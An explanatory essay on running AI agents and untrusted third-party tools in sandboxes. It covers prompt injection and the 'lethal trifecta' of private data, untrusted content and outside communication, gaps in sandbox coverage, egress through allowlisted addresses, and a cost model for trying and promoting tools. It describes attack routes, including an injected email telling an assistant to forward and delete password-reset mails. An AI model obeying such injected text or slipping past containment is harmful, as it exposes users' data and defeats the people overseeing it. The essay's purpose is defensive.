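# How sandboxed environments shape experimentation with AI agents and their tools

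## What a sandbox for an AI agent is, and the two claims made about it

A sandbox is an environment in which a program runs without free access to the rest of the computer or the network. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust. They now also use them to run AI agents and the tools that strangers write for those agents. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, running commands and reading the results.

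Suppose a developer wants her agent to answer questions from the company's customer database. In a public catalogue, she finds a free program that connects the two, from a publisher she has never heard of. She can install it on her work laptop, try it in a sandbox first, or not use it. Some people point out that the sandbox lets her learn with little effort or risk whether the program is any good. Others expect that sandboxes will lead her and many other developers to rely on programs nobody has checked.

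### What the developer has found

The program is an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers an agent one or more tools, such as searching files, sending a message or querying a database. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model, not the user, normally chooses which tool to call and when.

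*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a language model that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model first assembles a list of messages containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the list and produces output. If that output is a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps. Anything a tool returns is therefore added to the same list as the user's instructions.

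Strangers also publish skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, compare a tool to a single system call and a skill to a library routine that strings several calls together. The comparison makes skills sound slightly more predictable than they are, because a library routine does the same thing each time. Pirch and colleagues stress that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has just read. One good run is therefore weaker evidence that a skill works reliably than it would be for an ordinary program.

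People install MCP servers and skills from public catalogues called registries, which are large and grew quickly. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) count more than 16,000 public MCP servers by August 2025, most of them from the community rather than established companies. Pirch and colleagues put the skill marketplaces at over a million entries by May 2026. Almost anyone can publish, and Zhao and colleagues found that even the sites dedicated to MCP servers had no robust auditing. Developers are therefore left to check a tool's code, instructions, publisher and requested access themselves before trusting it. For an unfamiliar program, a proper check could easily take longer than the task the developer wanted the tool for.

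She still has a reason to look. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark where curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The effect of an unknown skill from a registry could fall inside or outside that range, and the obvious way to find out is to run it.

### Two risks in one tool

The more familiar danger is the server's code. Remote MCP servers run on the publisher's computers, and local ones run on the user's own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes local servers as programs that the user downloads and runs, and warns that they have the same privileges as the application that starts them. On the developer's laptop, a local server can probably reach her source code, her saved passwords and keys, and the company network. Security engineers use the term "blast radius"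 for the most damage a component could do with its access. In a sandbox with one folder of invented customer records and no credentials, the same server has a small blast radius, whatever its author intended. The guidance therefore recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

The less familiar danger is the text that the agent reads. A tool's description and its results both go into the list that the model reads, and *MCPGuard* (2025) explains that the model may fail to distinguish passive data from active instructions. If a web page or a database entry contains a sentence phrased as a command, the agent may carry it out. Prompt injection is the placing of text in something an agent reads so that the agent follows the text's author instead of its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that he coined the term by analogy with SQL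 injection, an older attack on databases that also works by mixing trusted and untrusted content. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to persuade a model to break its own rules.

A malicious publisher can exploit both routes. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who might want to compromise the machine running the server, manipulate the model, or deceive the human user. But prompt injection does not require a malicious publisher. A well-written email tool from an honest publisher still passes along whatever strangers put in their emails. The developer could read every line of the tool's code, find nothing wrong, and still have an agent that obeys the next hostile message, because reviewing the code does not check the text that will later pass through it.

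Remote servers remove only one of the two dangers. Their code never runs on her laptop, so it cannot read her files. But their output still reaches the model, and anything the agent sends them leaves her laptop.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In his example, an attacker sends an email assistant a message claiming that its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The inbox is the private data, the attacker's message is the untrusted content, and forwarding is the outside communication. If the assistant couldn't send mail, it might still follow the instructions and delete something, but the attacker would receive nothing.

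The trifecta is a property of the whole agent, and its three parts can come from different tools. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, because a user can then assemble all three parts without noticing. A tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages each look harmless alone, but together they complete the trifecta. If the developer tests only the database server in her sandbox, with invented records, she learns something about the server but very little about what will happen once it is used alongside her email tool and browser.

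Putting the whole agent in a sandbox does not solve the problem either. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that confining a single process cannot break the trifecta, because a legitimate step in an agent's work often needs all three ingredients at once. The paper suggests splitting the work into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network connection and the stage with a connection never sees that content. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, similarly warns that data the agent can read can still leak through any form of isolation that allows outbound traffic. Preventing leaks therefore depends heavily on egress control, meaning rules enforced outside the agent on which destinations it may contact.

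### Where sandboxes came from, and what agents change

Sandboxing is much older than AI agents. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a review of sandboxing research, observes that sandboxes turn up where people must use software components they cannot currently verify or trust. On shared servers, "jails" restricted each program's view of the file system and the network to keep one customer's software from interfering with another's. In 1993 researchers published a way to confine untrusted code to its own segment of memory. In 1996 Ian Goldberg and three colleagues introduced a restricted environment for the helper programs that web browsers used to open downloaded files. Java applets, small programs inside web pages, also ran in a sandbox. Later browsers and phones used sandboxing so widely that most people now rely on it all day without knowing it.

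There is also a separate tradition of quarantine. In the early 1990s, some organisations used a dedicated machine, nicknamed the sheep dip, to check incoming disks for viruses before anyone put them into another computer. Unlike a web page, which stays in its sandbox for as long as it runs, a disk went into normal use after the check. The developer's plan to try the server "in a sandbox first" follows the same procedure, so it is only as reliable as the check done in the sandbox.

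Agents do not fit either tradition very well. Wang and Zheng, who are promoting their own sandbox, list several mismatches, and three seem hard to dispute. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay that nobody would notice when starting a web service becomes irritating. It also needs the network to reach the model and to fetch packages and documentation, whereas the traditional way to handle a suspect program was to disconnect it. And the agent composes its commands as it goes, so nobody can specify in advance exactly what it should be allowed to do.

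The agent itself may also be a threat. In *SideKernel*, a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) treats the agent as the adversary and holds that the cause of its bad behaviour, whether an injected instruction or a model error, makes no difference to the defence. Older sandboxes mostly protected a user from a program, but here the user has also delegated her own judgement to the agent inside the sandbox.

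Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, but according to Anthropic's documentation, MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine unless the user puts the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. A developer who turns on only the built-in sandbox and then installs an unknown MCP server is therefore running that server directly on her laptop, perhaps while believing it is sandboxed.

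### The two claims

One claim is that isolation reduces the burden of trying an untrusted component. That burden is mostly the damage the component might do, but it also includes the work of setting up the trial and cleaning up afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, credits sandboxes with making clean-up easier too, since a controlled environment makes failures easier to diagnose and changes easier to undo. If the burden falls far enough, trials that were once too risky become worthwhile.

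The adoption claim is that because sandboxes make trials easy, more tools enter regular use unvetted than would without a sandbox. Regular use means use with real data or real credentials, and the step from a trial to regular use is called promotion. Trials themselves don't count as use here. If they did, the claim would be nearly trivial, because sandboxes are meant to make more trials possible.

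Both claims can be true because the cost claim is about a single trial and the adoption claim is about the total over many trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team without a sandbox installs four unknown servers a year directly on its laptops without vetting them. With a sandbox, the team tries forty and likes ten. Each of the forty trials is far safer than a laptop installation. If the team promotes all ten without reviewing the code, it now relies on ten unvetted servers instead of four. If it vets the ten before promoting them, it relies on no unvetted servers, even though it ran ten times as many trials.

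Whether the team ends up safer depends on three quantities, the first of which is how many more tools people try. A sandbox removes risk if they would otherwise have installed the tool on a laptop, but adds some if they would otherwise not have tried it. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% currently ran them in a sandbox and 51.5% never had. Of those who never had, 60% had not considered it. He recruited through his own professional network, a Zurich start-up community and his university, and calls the result an informal signal. If anything, the wider population probably uses sandboxes less, since a third of the sample worked in security. Prasakis asked about agents rather than unknown tools, but the answers suggest that without a sandbox, many developers would run a tool unprotected rather than avoid it.

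The team's total risk also depends on how much harm gets through the sandbox during a trial. If each sandboxed trial carries a twentieth of the risk of a laptop trial, the team's forty sandboxed trials carry as much risk as two laptop trials, half the risk of the four it ran before. If each carries a fifth, the forty carry as much risk as eight laptop trials, twice the earlier total. The fraction depends on what the developer mounts inside the sandbox, which network destinations she leaves open, and whether the boundary covers the tool at all.

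Another concern is the number of tools that people promote out of the sandbox unchecked. Zhao and colleagues note that connecting an MCP server takes little more than registering it with the application that runs the agent, so promotion can take minutes, while vetting takes much longer. A clean trial also makes it tempting to skip the vetting. The trial is evidence about one version of the code, run for a short time on whatever data was there, but it is easy to mistake for a check of the publisher, of later versions, or of how the tool behaves in combination with everything else the agent can reach. A developer who keeps the server in its sandbox permanently and gives it only the records it needs avoids most of this problem, though the server may then be of little use to her.

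## How an agent and its tools are isolated

The harm an agent can still do in a sandboxed trial depends on where the sandbox's limits are and which parts of the agent they cover. Tracing a single tool call makes both easier to see.

### One tool call from request to result

Suppose the developer puts a file of invented customer records in a sandbox and asks her agent how many of those customers cancelled last month. The model replies with a request to run a short script on the file. The request is only text, so nothing has happened yet. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) argues for sandboxes on the grounds that a model affects the world only through its tools, so a firm limit on the tools holds no matter what someone has persuaded the model to attempt. Marc Brooker is an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells such sandboxes.

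The software around the model now determines whether the script runs. It may first show a permission prompt asking the user to approve the action. Approval and isolation are separate controls. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, permission settings control whether a call runs, and isolation limits what the call can reach while it runs.

The script can do very little without system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It has to make one to open a file, contact a server or start another program. Course slides from the University of Virginia describe sandboxing as the filtering of these requests. *Isolation and Sandboxing* (2022), a set of Stanford course notes, adds that every request must pass through the filter and that the confined program must not be able to disable the filter and keep running.

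Cloudflare's *Sandbox*, a guide for people who build agents on Cloudflare's servers, includes sample code with typical limits. The agent gets one tool, which runs shell commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. That machine can't read the agent's storage, so a script running there can use customer records only if someone has put them on the machine. It also can't read the agent's environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. It has no internet connection unless the developer turns one on.

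The sample code also stops any command after 60 seconds, along with every process it started. Limits on time, memory and processors mainly protect against runaway programs and large bills, and they are useless if the program can change them. Akamai, which sells a similar product, says it enforces its limits in the surrounding system, where neither the agent nor the code it writes can raise them.

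When the script finishes, Cloudflare's sample returns the last 10,000 characters of the script's output to the model. Even this shortened output can contain a prompt injection hidden in one of the customer records. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes one defence. Tool calls in two of the company's products pass through proxies, intermediary programs that can inspect a result before the model reads it. Anthropic concedes that the inspection adds delay and isn't perfect.

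A sandbox also does not hide data from the company that runs the model. Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files it reads to Anthropic, or to another provider the user has chosen, whether or not it runs in a sandbox. If the developer replaced the invented records with real ones, Claude Code could send some of them off her laptop as a normal part of answering her question.

The environment usually persists after a call ends. Cloudflare's sample keeps the machine for ten minutes after the agent becomes inactive, and files last from one turn of the conversation to the next, so the agent can install a package once and reuse it later. But a hostile tool's changes can persist too, which is a good reason to discard the environment after testing an untrusted program.

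### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, argues that a sandbox must limit both files and network access to work. If it limits only files, a hostile program can send out anything it can still read, including the project it is working on. If it limits only the network, the hostile program can alter a file that a program outside the sandbox, with network access, will later run or obey.

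Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that a session with write access to certain configuration files can add commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic also publishes a sandbox runtime, a separate package that can confine any program and that blocks writes to several such files, even inside the project folder. On a Mac, the runtime checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the protected files at launch, so it does not cover a code repository that the agent creates during the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to check the writable folders after an unattended run.

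By default, the sandbox in Claude Code lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access. Because commands can read files, preventing secrets from leaving the laptop depends mainly on the network limit. Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested destination against an allowlist of approved addresses and asks the user about new ones.

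Allowlists control egress only coarsely, because they approve addresses and one address can offer many functions. A site that an agent downloads code from may also accept uploads. Anthropic used to treat its allowlist as a filter on destinations. After a researcher showed that files could leave one of its products through an approved address, the company began to treat each entry as permission to use every function at that address. Its proxy for that product now also checks that requests to Anthropic carry the token issued to the current session. GitLab, which runs a software development platform, similarly warns that if one of its agents takes over an approved service, the agent can reach whatever that service can reach.

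An unknown tool often needs to reach at least one network address to do its job, so the developer can't always block all network access. She has to decide which addresses to allow before she knows much about the tool.

### What different boundaries share with the computer

Isolation comes in several forms, which differ mainly in how much a confined program shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

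| Form | Shared with the host | Work to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock) | Kernel, installed programs, permitted files | Often one command, then exceptions for particular tools |
| Container | Kernel, mounted folders | An image with every program the agent needs, plus folder and network rules |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Host kernel, behind a second kernel | Similar to a container, plus a check that programs still run |
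| Virtual machine or microVM | Hardware, mounted folders | A guest operating system and a way to start and update it |
| Separate computer | Network connections | Another machine or a cloud account, and a way to move files |

In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run on the ordinary operating system, and the kernel blocks some of their requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap shows a process only the folders it has been granted. Landlock, a newer part of Linux, lets a program permanently give up some of its own access without an administrator's help. Landlock's developer began work in 2016 and took five years to get it into the kernel, according to HackerNoon's *The kernel is where sovereignty lives*.

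*Choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* (2026), a comparison by the software consultancy Scott Logic, rates process sandboxing as relatively little work because it doesn't require rebuilding the developer's machine, but also as weaker than containers and immature on Windows. Two users' accounts suggest that sandboxes need more work after they are switched on. *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* reports that the sandboxes built into coding agents often break, for instance when a programming language keeps its temporary files in an unusual folder. Software Wrighter Lab's *AI Tools #5* (2026) describes a long search for a combination of sandbox, agent and language model that could do useful work without getting stuck. These are only two people's experiences, but anyone who confines a program will sooner or later block something it needs.

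Each container has its own files and its own view of the system, but all containers on a machine use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a hostile program escape. Docker now sells microVMs, which are virtual machines cut down to start quickly, for running agents. In Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026), Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". He was announcing a product, but his admission carries some weight because the product competes with containers, the technology Docker is best known for.

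gVisor reduces the danger by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel answers most system calls itself, and a hostile program has fewer ways to reach the real one. The extra layer can slow some programs down, and a few may not run at all.

A virtual machine has its own full kernel. A program that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical computer among its virtual machines. Docker claims that its cloud microVMs start in the low hundreds of milliseconds, though slow startup is the usual objection to virtual machines. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends process isolation for coding agents, which need quick responses, and describes planned microVMs as desirable for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code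 from outside. A coding agent that a developer uses to try a stranger's server belongs to both categories.

Running an agent on a separate computer isolates it most completely. Microsoft rents out cloud PCs for agents, so that a compromise affects a disposable machine, and Anthropic runs Claude Code sessions in virtual machines on its own servers. Developers then have little to install, but they have to send their code to the company that runs the machine. *Agentics*, a blog post on coding agents by 12 Grams of Carbon, suggests that building such a service oneself could take a month.

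This ranking is based on the risk of escape to the host and is of little use for judging the risk of data theft. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* points out that any shared folder, proxy or credential changes what a sandbox guarantees, even if the product's name stays the same. Docker's microVMs, for example, separate the agent well from the laptop but leave the network broadly open by default, according to wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, one individual's analysis. If the developer cares most about her customer records, a process sandbox with no network access could well protect them better than a virtual machine with an open network.

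### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different isolation boundary for each of three products, based on what the agent needs to access and whether a typical user can judge its commands.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. Because no code runs on the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own systems and keep customers apart from one another. This setup also means that Claude cannot open the user's folders or keep a workspace between sessions.

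Claude Code would be of little use under those restrictions because it works with the developer's own files and programs. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who can read shell commands and already install packages written by strangers several times a week. But within weeks, users grew tired of the prompts and paid less attention to them. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, where commands run largely without prompts.

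This design is still vulnerable because a privileged process outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether to apply the sandbox. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can lead that process to run a command without confinement.

Cowork is an agent for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge shell commands, so it wanted isolation that didn't depend on their approval. It put the agent in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, where only Claude's settings folder and a folder the user selects are visible. Shared folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, its protected store for passwords, and the virtual machine gets a temporary token with narrower powers. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in the design. Two of them operate outside the virtual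 machine's kernel and would still work if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop, the software that calls the model and runs its tools, was inside the virtual machine. Nothing outside had the authority to make exceptions, which Anthropic saw as an advantage over Claude Code. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer and help fix the fault. It calls the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the code can access. That is a fair description for code the agent writes, but it is less reassuring about everything else the loop can start.

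Isolation also made monitoring harder for companies, because their security software could detect the virtual machine only as a single process and could not inspect the activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but it acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring.

### Tools that stay outside the sandbox

According to the documentation for Strands Agents, AWS's toolkit for building agents, a developer can either put the whole agent inside a sandbox or keep the agent outside and give it a sandbox in which to run code. The second arrangement is convenient because the agent keeps working if the sandbox crashes, and the model's credentials never have to enter the sandbox. Willison (2026) explored a version of this arrangement as a safer way to try language models on one's own machine. Its drawback is that only some of the work runs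 in the sandbox, and the user has to know which.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover local MCP servers, the agent's own file tools, or its hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. As a result, actions that look alike to the user can be restricted differently. The operating system enforces the sandbox's rules when the agent edits a file through a shell command, but only Claude Code's permission system restricts the agent when it edits the same file with its built-in tool.

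Cowork has a similar gap, which Anthropic created on purpose. Local MCP servers originally ran inside the virtual machine, but the company later moved them to the host. Anthropic says that servers inside the machine were harder to audit, that updates to the machine tended to break the software they depended on, and that some servers had to run on the host anyway because they worked with other programs on the user's computer, such as a database. It now treats local servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

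These reasons are sensible for a company that has to support the product. A server that connects an agent to a local database is useless if it can't reach the database, and making a narrow opening for each such server would probably take a lot of maintenance. But the result is awkward for anyone who hoped to test strangers' tools in Cowork. In the same article, Anthropic says users should treat any connector outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and run it first on fake data in a contained environment. Cowork's virtual machine no longer provides that environment for a local MCP server, so the developer has to find another.

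The move did not affect remote servers, where a tool's publisher can change its behaviour at any time after a developer has approved it. With a local tool, the developer can read the code and pin the version.

A user could easily miss this, because nothing in a new server's behaviour would show that it runs outside the sandbox. Product names add to the confusion. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell MCP Server* describes an MCP server that gives the agent a sandboxed shell, with no access to the host's files, network or credentials unless the user grants it. Installing it confines the commands that the agent sends to that shell, but not any other MCP server installed beside it.

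In Claude Code, the developer can use Anthropic's sandbox runtime to isolate a single local server she is unsure about, without sandboxing the whole program. This is probably the quickest option for a trial. The runtime is still a research preview, and the developer has to specify which folders and addresses it should allow. If its default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, using its strict built-in rules, so Anthropic warns users that a clean start doesn't prove their own settings are in force.

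GitLab uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime to confine its agents' tasks. If the runtime is missing or lacks the necessary privileges, the task still runs, but without protection, and a warning appears in the log. Administrators can now choose to make such tasks fail instead. Even then, GitLab cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image, because it only checks that a program with the right name is present.

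### Limits on each tool call

Even when a sandbox covers an agent and all its tools, everything inside it often has the same access. If the agent needs the password to the customer database, another tool in the same sandbox may be able to read that password too. Some newer designs therefore set limits for individual tool calls.

Nono is an open-source program for isolating agents from the company nolabs. Luke Hinds, who co-founded nolabs, objects in *Introducing nono* to sandboxes that rely on the agent to police itself. He built nono on Landlock and Seatbelt, so the kernel applies the limits to a process, and the process cannot then remove them. Help Net Security's July 2026 article *Nono* describes a newer feature that gives each tool call its own permissions. The call can use only the files and network addresses its task requires, and the permissions expire when the call finishes.

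Each tool also receives a fake key, which it includes in its requests in place of the real one. A proxy outside the sandbox receives each request, fetches the real key from a password store, and inserts it only if the request is going to the approved service. A hostile tool that copies every key it can find therefore gets none that it could use from another computer.

Stand-in credentials prevent the theft of a key but not its misuse. While the tool is running, it can still send the approved service any request that the real key permits. If the key allows the database server to delete customer records, a hostile server can delete them without having the key. To prevent this, the proxy has to check the content of requests as well, or the key has to grant fewer permissions. Anthropic does both in the cloud version of Claude Code. Its proxy for git, the system that developers use to store and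 share versions of code, accepts a limited credential from inside the sandbox. Before adding the real token, the proxy checks details such as whether the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch, or line of development.

nono is young. In the spring of 2026 the documentation for version 0.5.0 of nono called it an early alpha release without a comprehensive security audit. By July it had more than 80 contributors and at least one large corporate user, Datadog, which counts for something but isn't an audit. nolabs also tries to reduce the work of setting it up. Users can download ready-made profiles for popular agents, which nolabs publishes in a registry that also accepts packages from outside developers. A profile determines what an agent may reach, so a user who downloads one from a stranger has one more thing to vet.

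AWS's Strands Box goes further, with rules that depend on what the agent has already done. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes the system, which AWS released in October 2026 as a developer preview for recent Macs. Seatbelt confines the agent so that its actions have to pass through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. Each checkpoint submits actions to a policy engine, which blocks any that no rule permits. All four checkpoints record events in a shared history.

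The history allows rules that an ordinary allowlist cannot express. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from the customer-data folder, whether through a shell command or a Python script. Brooker's other examples include letting the agent publish code only after the tests have passed and capping its payments at $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post three Slack messages within ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait and try again.

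The rule about customer data applies to Willison's lethal trifecta. The agent may read private records and may use the internet, but it can't use the internet after reading the records. Wang and Zheng's stages separate these actions in advance, whereas Strands Box can let the agent choose its own order because it can block the step that would complete the trifecta.

A hurried user could easily create a gap in this protection, because Strands Box also lets users grant the agent direct access to files. Only the operating system enforces these grants, so the policy engine neither checks nor records reads of those files. If the developer grants the customer-data folder this way, the agent can read it without triggering the rule against later web requests.

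Strands Box uses stand-in credentials too, and its gateway replaces them with real keys as requests leave. All these functions require a lot of new code on the trusted side of the boundary. Lampson, in *Making Untrusted Code Useful*, defines a system's trusted computing base as the parts that must work for the system to be secure, and says it must be small for people to have high assurance. Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box has more trusted code than simpler sandboxes, including complex interpreters for shell commands and Python. AWS wrote that code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily, but Brooker warns that "bugs could mean bypassed policy".

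Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a serious drawback. The company reports that, across its three products, established hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up, while components it had built itself failed. AWS expects control over sequences of actions to justify the additional code, and it may well be right for an agent with many legitimate uses of sensitive data. For a short trial of an unknown tool on invented records, a simpler sandbox with no credentials and no network offers less to attack and requires fewer decisions.

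Someone also has to write the rules. Brooker acknowledges that Dogwood, the policy language in Strands Box, can look hard to read and write, and recommends letting capable coding agents write it. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Help Net Security, December 2026) describes a service AWS has since built for this purpose, in which a language model drafts policies from a company's documents and records of past tool calls. The service then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to find rules that conflict and paths to resources outside the approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, the company can see which past calls it would have blocked. The proof can establish that a policy forbids access to a given database, but not that the company was right to approve the access it did. The service also has no past calls to learn from when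 a tool has never been used.

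## How isolation changes the decision to try an unknown tool

A developer who finds a promising tool that none of her colleagues has used must guess whether it will help her, whether it is hostile, and how much damage it could do. A simple numerical model helps show how those guesses combine in her decision to try the tool, and where a sandbox changes that decision. The numbers are invented for illustration.

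### When a single trial is worth it

Without a sandbox, a trial pays on average if

qV > c + pL

Here q is the chance that the tool is useful, V is what a useful tool is worth to her, and c is the cost of the time she spends testing. The chance that the tool is harmful is p, and L is the loss a harmful tool would cause with full access to her laptop. With a sandbox, a trial pays if

qV > c + s + prL

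where s is the cost of setting up the sandbox and r is the share of the loss that still gets through.

Suppose one unknown tool in five is useful and a useful one is worth $500, so the average trial brings in $100. Testing a tool takes $20 worth of a user's time, which leaves $80 to set against the risk of harm. If a harmful tool with full access would cost $20,000, the user should accept at most a 0.4% chance of harm, or one harmful tool in 250. Now suppose a sandbox costs $5 to set up and cuts the loss to a tenth, or $2,000. That leaves $75, and the highest chance of harm the user should accept rises to 3.75%, or about one tool in 27.

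For a tool with a 1% chance of being harmful, the average loss is $200 on the laptop and $20 in the sandbox, so the tool is worth trying in the sandbox but not on the laptop. Kasm, a company that sells disposable workspaces for running such tools, makes this argument to security teams. It overstates the case when it says they can approve new tools within days because "the answer no longer depends on the tool being trustworthy", since it also tells customers to review each tool before anyone runs it. In the model, a tool's trustworthiness still matters in a sandbox, but a tenth as much.

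The sandbox doesn't reduce c. If testing a tool took $100 of her time, the trial wouldn't pay even with no risk of damage. A sandbox therefore leads to more trials only where fear of damage was deterring people, and Prasakis's survey suggests that many developers aren't deterred.

### Smaller losses per trial, larger losses in total

Without a sandbox, the developer has a reason to be choosy. Say she tries only ten tools, all from publishers with some reputation, and each has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Her expected losses total $400, and after paying for her time she is $400 ahead.

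With a sandbox she can be less choosy, so she tries a hundred tools with an average p of 1%. The expected loss per trial is now $20, half the earlier figure, even though the tools are five times as likely to be harmful. Because she runs ten times as many trials, her total expected losses rise to $2,000, but her net benefit also rises, to $5,500.

The sandbox made the average trial safer, but total losses rose because the developer ran more trials. The developer accepted more total risk and gained enough in return to justify it. Anthropic describes a similar trade in its May 2026 article on containment. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. It now does so routinely, because failures have become less likely and leaving capable agents unused means giving up more. The trade has limits, though. In April 2026 the company held back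 a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.

Averages also don't show how large each loss could be. The $400 average loss from the ten laptop trials reflects a 2% chance of losing $20,000. The $2,000 average loss from the hundred sandboxed trials reflects a 63% chance of at least one loss, each of $2,000. A small company that could absorb several $2,000 losses but not a single $20,000 one might prefer the sandbox even if it gained nothing on average.

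The average p can also mislead her. If she starts with the most reputable tools and works her way down, the last few of the hundred are probably the most dangerous and the least useful. Some could have a p above the 3.75% limit even if the average is well below it. She should stop when the next tool is no longer worth trying, which could be well before the total turns negative.

### Promotion decides most of the outcome

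Now suppose the developer moves the 20 useful tools out of the sandbox and gives them full access without checking them, and that harmful tools are as likely to seem useful as any others. If p is 1%, this adds $4,000 in expected losses, twice the expected losses from all hundred trials, and the net benefit falls from $5,500 to $1,500. If p is 2%, the developer loses a net $4,500. The developer breaks even when p is 1.25%.

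At 2%, she could go through the whole process without making a decision that looked wrong at the time. Each trial seems to be worth $35 on average. When a tool has proved useful, promoting it seems worthwhile too, because she gains $500 and risks an average of $400. The mistake is that she has counted the same $500 twice, once to justify the trial and once to justify the promotion. If the tool has to be promoted before it earns anything, the trial is only worth running if

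qV > c + s + prL + qpL

The extra term is the loss from promotion. With it included, each tool she tries at 2% costs her $45 on average.

The two loss terms add up to (r + q)pL. The sandbox alone lets through 10% of the loss, but the total rises to 30% because one tool in five later gets full access. That is still much less than the 100% that would get through if the developer installed all hundred tools on her laptop. Trying tools in a sandbox removes the 80 useless ones before they can reach anything valuable, even if she never reads their code. The danger is that she tries many tools she would otherwise have left alone, then gives full access to the ones she likes.

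Instead of promoting the tool with full access, she could keep it in its sandbox, if it is useful there, or promote it with limited access. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change live data. She could also check the tool before promoting it. The table gives the net benefit of a hundred sandboxed trials under each option, assuming the check costs $50 per tool and catches 80% of harmful tools without rejecting any good ones.

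| What happens to the 20 useful tools | Net at p = 1% | Net at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in the sandbox and are just as useful there | $5,500 | $3,500 |
| Full access, no check | $1,500 | −$4,500 |
| Limited access that cuts L to $5,000, no check | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Full access after the check | $3,700 | $900 |

At a p of 2%, checking each promoted tool costs $50 and prevents $320 of expected losses. Kasm puts the review earlier, before the first run. Checking all hundred tools at that point would cost $5,000 instead of $1,000, but it would also remove most of the harmful ones before they could do damage in the sandbox. At a p of 2%, the net benefit is $100 if she checks first and $900 if she checks later. With a weaker sandbox, one that lets through more than an eighth of the loss, it is cheaper to check every tool before running it.

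The model can't show whether people do check tools at this point. But it suggests that a company with a good sandbox and time for only one careful review should review a tool before promoting it rather than before trying it.

### What a clean trial teaches

The developer learns from a trial whether the tool is useful. She may also learn something about whether it is safe, for instance if it tries to contact an address it doesn't need.

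How much she learns depends on how often a harmful tool would show signs of harm during a trial. If half of all harmful tools did, a clean result would lower p from 2% to about 1%. If only one in ten did, it would lower p to 1.8%, a change too small to matter much. Her precautions make the lower rate more likely, because in a sandbox without credentials, a tool designed to steal them may do nothing suspicious.

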